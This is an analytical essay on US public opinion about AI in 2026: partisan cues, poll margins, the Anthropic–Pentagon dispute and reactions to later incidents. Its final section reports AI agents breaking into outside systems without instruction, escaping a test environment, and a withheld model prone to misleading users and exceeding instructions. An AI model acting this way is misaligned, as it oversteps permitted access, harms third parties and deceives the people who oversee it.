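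Open conflict between the parties may also change how people weigh arguments. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in an experiment published in 2013. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes how they varied the strength of the arguments for and against a policy, and whether people saw no party cues, cues from unpolarised parties, or cues from polarised ones. When the parties were polarised, people tended to side with their own even if its argument was weaker. If the parties become firmly divided over AI, evidence about a company's safety may therefore influence people less than it does now.

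### Republicans who don't follow Trump

In the October AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. If 45% of adults are Republicans or lean that way, at least a quarter of that group must disapprove, because everyone else makes up only 55% of adults. Still, the figure reflects opinion about Trump more than opinion about AI, because many people who dislike a president disapprove of whatever he does.

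About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling it. In an April Fox News poll, 13% of Republican voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better. In the same poll, independents, who have no party leader to follow, were at least as negative about AI as Democrats (64% of independents and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably).

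Opinion on data centres is better evidence against the idea that voters simply follow their party's leaders. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans between February–March and June–July 2026. The Republican rise of 15 points exceeds its margin of error of about eight. Opposition grew at least as fast among Republicans as among Democrats, even though a Republican president was promoting the industry. We would expect both parties to move in the same direction if people were reacting to costs or local disputes. But they may still have followed elite cues from local politicians, such as a Republican mayor who opposes a data centre.

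In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested whether voters would punish politicians for supporting AI companies. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly warned against pre-emption. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. When asked about an AI system that went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% favoured major financial penalties for the company. Support for regulation was strong among both Trump voters and Democratic voters.

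In the survey's experiment, each respondent considered one candidate for Congress, whose party and position varied at random. The candidate supported either liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants serving data centres. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates who supported liability gained support among both parties' voters. Republican candidates who supported limits on state AI laws lost support among Republican voters in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, but gained it in the states where he had done worst.

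Trump's supporters in his safest states rejected a policy he favored, but the question described it as a candidate's position, and many respondents may not have known that Trump agreed. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that some would have changed their answers if they had known. The difference between states also has a partisan explanation. Pre-emption would mostly block laws made by whichever party controls the state, so a Republican in California has more reason to want it than one in Utah.

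People seem to judge a regulator partly by who runs it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats.

The comparisons between states are also imprecise. Dividing the sample by the candidate's party and position, the voter's party and three types of state gives 36 groups averaging about 170 people. If half of a group say the position makes no difference and the rest split evenly, the margin of error on the candidate's net gain is about 11 points. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding about Republicans in Democratic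 states.

The survey also measured agreement with statements by five public figures. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to show moral discernment won the most agreement (60%), followed by Hawley's attack on AI (44%) and statements by OpenAI's Sam Altman on scientific progress (38%), Sacks on cutting red tape (35%) and the investor Marc Andreessen on the moral duty to develop AI (32%).

Respondents saw the statements without the speakers' names. Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a summary of the survey, names several speakers, so readers could mistake the survey for a comparison of their influence. Each speaker had only one statement, so speaker, topic and tone changed together. The results can't show whether Republicans would follow Hawley rather than Sacks, or whether Democrats would have rejected Hawley's words if they had known he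 said them. They show only that some statements were more popular than others, and few people would object to a statement recommending moral discernment, regardless of who made it.

### How AI became attached to older disputes

State legislators had to consider AI before most voters did, and at first they had few party cues to guide them. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 with four case studies of state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. About two-thirds of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties disagreed about the remedy, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favouring formal government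 regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so these figures are rough.

The case studies suggest that AI can become a party issue depending on how people define the problem, which policy they propose, who speaks for it, and which older area of politics it becomes attached to. In Idaho, a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial initially required proof that the software was free of racial bias. After some legislators disputed that such bias existed, the Republican sponsor shifted his argument to transparency, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that opened the software to public inspection. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews had support from both parties, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.

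Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over discrimination by insurers' algorithms. The next year, a law restricting facial recognition won more Republican support. Industry and civil rights groups dominated the insurance hearings, where no academics testified, while six academics supported the facial recognition bill. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academics helped win over Republicans. That is plausible, but Republicans may have found the facial recognition law easier to accept because it mainly restricted police and public schools rather than private businesses.

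If AI becomes partisan by becoming tied to older party disputes, party gaps should be larger on regulation and the environment than on privacy or general concern. The 2026 polls mostly show this pattern. Unless otherwise noted, figures in the table come from Annenberg's June–July survey. Its margin of error for gaps between the parties is about seven points.

| Opinion in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
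|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
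| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 56% | 49% | 7 |

The partisan gap over the speed of AI development also fits cue theory, because Trump has argued publicly against slowing down. But most Republicans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, even though their own party is in power. The parties also seem to differ less over the gravest danger than over what to do about it. In July 2023, about three-quarters of each party's voters thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In October 2026, most supporters of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was important.

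AI may also become partisan through people's beliefs about the economy. In a 2026 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom they expected AI to help and harm. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that this produced four groups. Some people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while a significant portion expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. Those who saw AI as a threat were more likely to support policies that delay job losses than policies that help workers adapt.

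According to the abstract of an earlier version, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, these economic beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and politicians could easily exploit the division. The survey can't show whether people took the beliefs from their party or chose a party that suited them. If the beliefs came first, a politician who attacks AI companies may be organising voters around an opinion they already held rather than creating it.

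*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they expect AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. This is only weak evidence against cue theory, since few voters know what their local councillor thinks about AI. Party leaders may have had less effect so far in other countries. Battiston and colleagues describe AI as not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies.

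### Could jobs or age explain the change?

Fear of job losses fits the change in concern about AI much better among Democrats than among Republicans. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% to 75% in Pew's surveys, while their general concern about AI rose by ten points. Among Republicans, the share expecting fewer jobs hardly changed (70% and 68%), yet general concern fell by six points. Something other than the outlook for jobs must have reassured Republicans, and Trump's support for AI is an obvious candidate.

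Young Democrats can't account for most of their party's ten-point rise in concern. Concern among all adults under 30 rose from 39% to 55% between 2024 and 2026. If a fifth of Democrats are under 30, and those young Democrats' concern rose by the same 16 points, they added about three of the ten points. Even if their concern had risen by 25 points, they would have added five.

*The Politics of AI*, a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that education and occupation don't explain why Democrats see a higher risk of losing their jobs to AI than Republicans do. Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI, and they use it more often, though education explains the difference in use. The remaining gap in perceived risk suggests that political messages or values influence how much people fear losing their jobs to AI.

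Personal experience with AI is an even less likely explanation. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But Annenberg found that heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29% versus 54%). If using AI reassures people, Democrats' greater use should have made them less worried than Republicans.

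Long-standing values don't explain the reversal either. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, people who favoured greater equality were more supportive of AI, which fits Democrats' lower concern at the time. Those values are unlikely to have reversed in five years. Democrats may instead have changed their minds about whom AI benefits, after seeing technology executives grow close to Trump. In the Axios Harris ranking, views of OpenAI have also divided by party, but views of Anthropic have not.

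Some people may have changed party rather than their opinion of AI, but this could explain only a little of the shift. Losing supporters could alone have raised concern among Democrats from 46% to 56% only if nearly a fifth of them had left the party and none of those who left were more concerned than excited.

### Following the same people

To test these explanations properly, researchers need a panel, a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. It should start before a party leader takes a position, and ask about people's party, jobs, use of AI and sources of news as well as their opinion of AI. Researchers could then estimate two equations from the answers at interviews 1 and 2:

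opinion of AI₂ = a + b × opinion of AI₁ + c × party₁ + d × fear for job₁

party₂ = e + f × party₁ + g × opinion of AI₁

If people adopt their party's view, c should be large and g close to zero, because party predicts later opinion of AI but not the reverse. If they choose a party that shares their view of AI, g should be large. If fear for jobs causes the change, d should be large, and leaving that fear out of the model should make party look more important than it is. A large c wouldn't prove that leaders were responsible, since Democrats and Republicans also differ in their values and in the news they see. To test that, the researchers would need to check whether opinions changed soon after a leader spoke, and mostly among people who had heard the leader.

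The closest existing panel is Annenberg's, which surveyed 1,241 people in both spring and summer 2026. But both interviews took place after Trump had embraced the industry, so they can't be used to measure the effect of that change. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was only 0.64, even though the national figure barely changed. Some people had changed their minds, while others had probably answered differently because something else came to mind that day. Telling these groups apart takes at least three interviews, ideally with some before and some after a sudden change in a leader's position, such as Trump's order against Anthropic.

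## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Trump condemned Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on how the American military could use its AI. The episode resembles the most informative part of the missing experiment, in which a company behaves carefully and a prominent figure criticises it anyway. If people judge companies by their conduct, Anthropic should have gained support among voters of both parties. If they follow their leaders, Republicans should have turned against it once Trump did.

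Refusing put Anthropic's business at risk, so people had less reason to dismiss the refusal as advertising. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, puts the military contract at about $200 million, only about 1% of the company's annual revenue. But the government's penalties could have forced every company doing business with the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products.

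### From the ultimatum to the lawsuit

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, though it denied interest in those two uses. On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Military officials threatened to cancel the contract, to take more control of Anthropic's products under a Cold War law, or to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand on Thursday, according to *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

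On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and called the company "Leftwing nut jobs". *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day. OpenAI also announced that day that it would supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic sued the government on 9 March.

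Elites did not divide neatly by party. Elon Musk attacked Anthropic, but some Republican lawmakers questioned the Pentagon's approach, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led a military AI project. Hours before announcing OpenAI's own deal, Sam Altman said he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it cared about safety. A Republican who followed the news closely could therefore have heard cues on both sides, though Trump's cues reached far more people.

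### Opinion before Trump's order

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum and two days before Trump's order. ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The think tank gets some of its funding from technology companies, which would rather set limits on their products themselves.

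Most people (56%) had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those aware of it, 50% thought that penalising Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security. Republicans in this group leaned the other way, with 44% calling penalties necessary and 39% calling them overreach. That five-point lead is within the margin of error, which is about ten points if "aware" means the 44% who had heard at least something and a third of them (about 290 people) were Republicans.

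Republicans' views also depended heavily on the question asked. In the same survey, 65% of them agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. But only 43% would let companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 54% supported using emergency laws to force companies to comply. A majority of Republicans were therefore willing to overrule AI companies before Trump attacked Anthropic, though some may have been following Hegseth, whose threats were already public.

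### Opinion after it

In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), the polling firm Change Research reported a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from 8 to 12 March. After respondents were given a description of Anthropic's and Hegseth's positions, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research named no outside sponsor and used the results to promote its data service.

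Demand Progress, which opposes warrantless surveillance, commissioned a 6–8 March survey of 1,251 likely voters. The survey also asked about a surveillance law that was due to expire in April. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) highlights the 53% who thought the government should not be able to compel companies to give the military unrestricted access to AI. It omits the 55% of Republicans who thought the government should be able to, which the pollster, Data for Progress (2026), reports in its full results.

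Both pollsters asked people to choose a side, but many would have preferred a compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults from the same weekend, asked what the government should do if a company refused such uses. The most common answer was to negotiate limits (41%), while 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% would require it to allow the uses and 31% weren't sure. This sponsor had also taken a side. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) discloses that the group's president and a vice president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

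YouGov asked the most neutral question in a poll for *The Economist*, which had no campaign to promote. The question didn't mention Anthropic, Trump or Hegseth. In *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), 44% said companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their AI tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants.

### Did Republicans follow Trump?

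No pollster seems to have published results for the same question from before and after Trump's order. The table lists the closest matches, with the percentage of each party's supporters who sided with the company and the percentage who sided with the government. Dashes mark figures that ITIF didn't publish.

| Question | Republicans, company | Republicans, government | Democrats, company | Democrats, government |
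|---|---|---|---|---|
| May companies restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons? (ITIF, 25 February) | 43% | – | 58% | – |
| May companies restrict military use? (YouGov, 6–9 March) | 24% | 47% | 64% | 10% |
| Should the government use emergency laws to force companies to comply? (ITIF, 25 February) | 29% | 54% | 57% | 28% |
| Should it be able to compel access for military operations? (Data for Progress, 6–8 March) | 36% | 55% | 67% | 27% |
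| Should it be able to compel access to analyse citizens' personal data? (Data for Progress, 6–8 March) | 52% | 40% | 74% | 23% |
| Anthropic or Hegseth? (Change Research, 8–12 March) | 14% | 62% | 78% | 4% |

Answers to the two questions about restricting use suggest a large shift among Republicans, whose support for companies was 19 points lower after the order, while Democrats' support was six points higher. But answers to the questions about compulsion show almost no shift towards the government. Republican support for compulsion was 54% before the order and 55% after, and the gap between the parties' opposition to it was 28 points before and 31 after.

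Question wording could explain much of the 19-point fall. ITIF's question mentioned domestic surveillance, which many Republicans dislike, while YouGov's mentioned only military use. Data for Progress asked the same people about personal data and military operations. Republicans were 16 points less likely to side with the companies on military operations than on personal data, and Democrats were seven points less likely.

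If the change of wording between the ITIF and YouGov polls had similar effects, it would account for most of the fall in Republicans' support for companies. The rise among Democrats would then be harder to explain, since their support should have fallen by about seven points but rose by six. They may have sided with a company because Trump attacked it. This is a rough calculation, and the questions about compulsion don't settle the matter. Opposition to compulsion rose by ten points among Democrats and seven among Republicans, while support for it barely changed in either party. Fewer people were unsure in the later poll, which could explain both rises without any reaction to Trump.

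Naming a politician may have divided the parties further. Among Republicans who chose a side, 34% backed the companies in YouGov's poll and 18% backed Anthropic in Change Research's, which named Hegseth. Among Democrats, the shares were 86% and 95%. Cue theory predicts this divergence. However, Change Research surveyed registered voters rather than all adult citizens. It also told them that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Those arguments could have divided people even without his name.

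The United States began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and Republicans may have become less willing to let a company restrict the military once the country was at war. Comparing polls across these two weeks therefore can't separate the effect of the war from the effect of Trump's attack on Anthropic.

### Downloads and cancellations

Some people also changed which AI apps they used. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, about four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before. American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 60% over the same two days,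 which suggests that some people were willing to pay for Claude as well as download it.

On Monday 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775% the previous Saturday. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Customers' anger may have pushed him to do this, but OpenAI employees had also backed Anthropic's position.

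These percentages make the reaction look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could have doubled its audience by attracting fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily American users than in the previous week. Claude had already been gaining before the refusal. It rose from 124th place in Apple's American app store on 28 January to first on 28 February, but it apparently gained about 100 of those places before 22 February. A new feature that let people transfer another chatbot's memory of them to Claude may also have helped.

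Amodei's refusal was public by Thursday evening and Trump's order came late on Friday, which is a little evidence that the refusal better explains Friday's rise in downloads. By Saturday, people could have been reacting to the refusal, Trump's insult, OpenAI's deal or just the publicity. Downloads of Google's Gemini also rose by 9%, although Google had no part in the week's announcements.

Most Americans did not come to admire Anthropic. In late April, half of them had never heard of Amodei, 12% viewed him favourably and 13% unfavourably, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), which recorded 1,087 adults' spoken answers to open questions, most respondents couldn't tell AI companies apart, though several praised Anthropic for its stand. Democrats and Republicans rated Anthropic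 almost equally in Axios' May reputation ranking, despite the partisan divide over the dispute.

### Conduct, dislike of Trump, or older views

People may have sided with Anthropic because they approved of what it did, disliked the men attacking it, or already opposed surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dislike of the administration probably explains some of the support. The Economist/YouGov (2026) survey that included the question about military AI also found that 55% disapproved of Trump's performance as president, and that 43% viewed Hegseth unfavourably and 29% favourably. A Democrat who knew nothing about Claude could easily have chosen Anthropic over Hegseth. But dislike of Trump can't explain why Republicans opposed compelled access to citizens' personal data by 52% to 40%, while the same respondents supported it for military operations. They seem to have cared how the government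 would use the technology.

This result is among the better evidence that people consider the substance of a dispute, but they considered the government's conduct more than the company's. They may also have been expressing long-held opinions. In October 2025, Gallup had already found Republicans more likely than Democrats to expect AI to improve national security. In its March survey, Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the military using AI to select targets, without mentioning any company. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27% and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. That divide is almost as wide as the one over whether companies may restrict military use, so people's views of military AI could account for most of the divide over restrictions. But the dispute may have influenced those views, because Quinnipiac asked three weeks after Trump's order.

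*The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), a commentary from the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that Anthropic's two limits matched the views of a public that already distrusted AI. If so, the company may have gained support by agreeing with people rather than by showing that it could handle danger. A poll could test how much politicians influenced opinion by telling half its respondents that a Republican administration made the demand and the other half that a Democratic one did.

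Even if people approved of Anthropic's conduct, that would be only indirect evidence that they reward safety performance. Refusing to help with surveillance or autonomous weapons shows a company's values more than its skill at preventing a catastrophe, since a company could refuse both and still test its models badly. In Earle and Siegrist's terms, the refusal is a reason for trust rather than confidence.

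Amodei's one argument about performance was that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In the ITIF survey, 75% of adults agreed that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. But Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic had helped cause the problem by exaggerating what its technology could do. Someone who shares her view could agree with both of Anthropic's limits and still think less of the company.

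## The incidents and warnings of summer and autumn 2026

In the Pentagon dispute, a company kept to its limits and politicians attacked it. A few months later, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without being told to, and researchers, company heads and a prime minister soon warned the public about AI. If people judge companies by safety performance, the incidents should have damaged opinion of the companies responsible, especially OpenAI. If people follow elites, opinion of AI should have worsened with the warnings, then split by party once Trump took a side.

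### What happened, and when the public heard

On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking up medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but notified the Australian government only on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. It emailed a public inbox that officials check once a day, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

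The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. No earlier poll could reflect it, however much people care about safety.

OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour in mid-September, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

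The warnings came mostly from people inside the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The story spread well beyond the technology press. ABC11, a North Carolina television station, carried an Associated Press report on it, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

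| Date in 2026 | Conduct and disclosures | Elite messages |
|---|---|---|
| May | A Google model enters three companies' systems during a test | – |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | – |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | Over 1,300 AI company employees call for tools to slow development |
| 7 September | – | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government | – |
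| Mid-September | OpenAI discloses six more cases | Company leaders call for a slowdown |
| 23 September | The Medicare breach becomes public | Albanese calls it unacceptable |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises to Australia and withholds a new model | Trump and company heads announce the White House accord, which relies on companies to police themselves |
| 9 October | – | OpenAI announces that it has dismissed three safety researchers |
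| 10 November | – | Australia's government announces an AI safety regulator |

Some of these events were both elite cues and evidence of safety performance. Coxon's post was both a warning and an insider's account of how two companies behave. The dismissals were company conduct as well as a message. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, while they accused the company of putting its interests before safety.

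The events of 29 September are especially hard to classify. Trump announced that day that the companies would police themselves, and OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Qubit reports that in tests the model had been more likely to mislead users and exceed its instructions. Withholding a model for that reason is good safety performance, so even people who ignored Trump had some reason to think better of OpenAI that week.

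### Which changes are larger than chance

Two polling series covering parts of this period show opinion of AI moving in opposite directions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times. Another 11% thought the effect was positive, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that net favourability towards AI rose from −9 in September to +1 in a survey on 1–5 October.

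For a change in a single percentage, the margin of error is

1.96 × √( d × [ p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ ] )

where 1 and 2 are the two surveys and d is again the design effect. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents and a stated margin of three points, which implies a design effect of about 1.2. If the August poll was similar, the margin on the three-point rise is 4.1 points. Even if opinion had not changed at all, two such polls would differ by three points or more about 15% of the time.

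The 39% was also the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but this is weak evidence that opinion changed. If the pollster had asked monthly and opinion had stayed the same, the September figure would still have had about a one in seven chance of being the highest.

Net favourability has a larger margin of error, because a person who switches from an unfavourable view to a favourable one changes it twice over. If f is the favourable share and u the unfavourable share, the margin on a change is

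1.96 × √( d × { [ f₁ + u₁ − (f₁ − u₁)² ] / n₁ + [ f₂ + u₂ − (f₂ − u₂)² ] / n₂ } )

Navigator interviews about 1,000 registered voters for each survey (Navigator Research, *Navigator Update 05.07.2026*, 2026). The share of respondents who were favourable rose from 42% in September to 46% in October, while the unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45%. The table uses a design effect of 1.2 for both series.

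| Change | Size in points | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, August to September) | +3 | 4.1 | −1.1 to +7.1 |
| Net favourability of AI (Navigator, September to October) | +10 | 9.2 | +0.8 to +19.2 |

Unlike the Reuters/Ipsos rise, the Navigator rise is larger than chance would usually produce, but the true improvement could have been anywhere from about one point to 19. The Navigator rise would fall within the margin of error if the design effect were above about 1.4, and Annenberg's 2026 survey had one of 1.67.

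The only change in these two series that probably reflects a real shift was towards liking AI, and it came at the end of a month full of incidents and warnings. The two series cover different weeks, so they don't contradict each other. Americans may have become more worried until late September and then calmed down, but the evidence that they became more worried is weak.

### Republicans before and after the White House summit

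Much of the Navigator rise came from Republicans, whose net favourability towards AI went from −1 to +15. If they made up 40% of the sample, they contributed 6.4 of the ten points, and everyone else's net favourability rose by only about six points.

Cue theory offers an obvious explanation. Trump had already dismissed warnings about AI, and in the days before the October survey he met the heads of AI companies and argued that the companies should regulate themselves. His supporters may have stopped worrying because they heard that he wasn't worried.

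With about 400 Republicans in each survey, their 16-point rise has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is only just larger than chance would explain. The difference between their rise and other voters' has a margin of about 19 points, so Republicans may not have moved more than other voters. Navigator also reports a 22-point rise among men aged 55 and over, but a pollster who compares many groups will nearly always find some large changes by chance.

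A White House event can also dominate the news without reaching most voters. At the summit, Trump signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about the new name, though they could still have heard about the summit.

September may also have been the unusual month. In Navigator Research's December 2025 survey, 49% of voters viewed AI favourably and Republicans' net favourability was +17, so by October Republicans had roughly returned to their earlier position. If so, the change to explain is their 18-point fall between December and September, which is also larger than its margin of error. Prominent warnings, the hacking incidents or nine months of disputes over data centres could have caused the fall. If the warnings did, Republicans became more worried while Trump was defending the industry, and their views recovered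 after he publicly answered its critics. That sequence fits a contest between rival elites, but three surveys are too few to establish it.

A poll for Politico suggests that many of Trump's voters were undecided between those elites. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries on 13–15 September. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI and 40% wanted it to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the survey.

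### Concern was already high

Other polls show little movement over the summer. In March, 55% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In its survey of 24–27 September, 53% said so, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet, but its figures on human survival and trust in AI executives match those Quinnipiac published. In October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025.

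In September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm. This is weak evidence that the summer's events alarmed them, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The CBS and AP-NORC polls from the same autumn also show how common concern was, but not how much the incidents added to it.

Trust in the industry had also begun to fall well before these incidents. Laughlin reports that it peaked in Morning Consult's tracking in October 2025 and then softened. If it fell further in September 2026, part of that drop might have continued the earlier trend.

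High concern could hide the effect of an incident in two ways. People who already think AI companies are careless learn little from another careless act, so an incident might confirm their opinion without changing it. An incident might also move people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, which would leave the total of concerned people the same. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 35% somewhat concerned, so many people could still have become more concerned.

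One pollster's results can't reliably fill gaps in another's series, because the differences between pollsters are far larger than any likely effect of the incidents. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the beginning of March found 26% positive about AI and 46% negative, as Fortune (2026) reports. Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* reports that in July the polling firm HarrisX found 56% of registered voters favourable and 36% unfavourable. Net opinion of AI was therefore 40 points higher in the HarrisX poll, even though OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach that month. This gap is more likely to be explained by the 28% of NBC's respondents who took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, than by a real rise over four months.

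One October result suggests that the incidents affected what people worry about. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH. Majorities in every party and age group thought the hacking risk was high. In Anthropic's late-2025 survey, job loss had been the most common worry. However, the two surveys used different lists and questions, and some respondents in the October poll may have been thinking of criminals who use AI rather than agents acting by themselves.

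### Incidents and warnings that arrived together

Even a large and reliable change in national opinion wouldn't show whether people had reacted to the incidents or to the warnings. The change between two polls is a single number, with at least three unknown parts:

change in opinion = effect of incidents + effect of warnings + effect of everything else

If concern really rose by three points between August and September, the incidents might have caused the whole rise, or the warnings might have. The incidents might also have added five points while Trump's reassurances took away two. A bigger sample would give a more precise estimate of the total change, but it wouldn't show how much each factor contributed.

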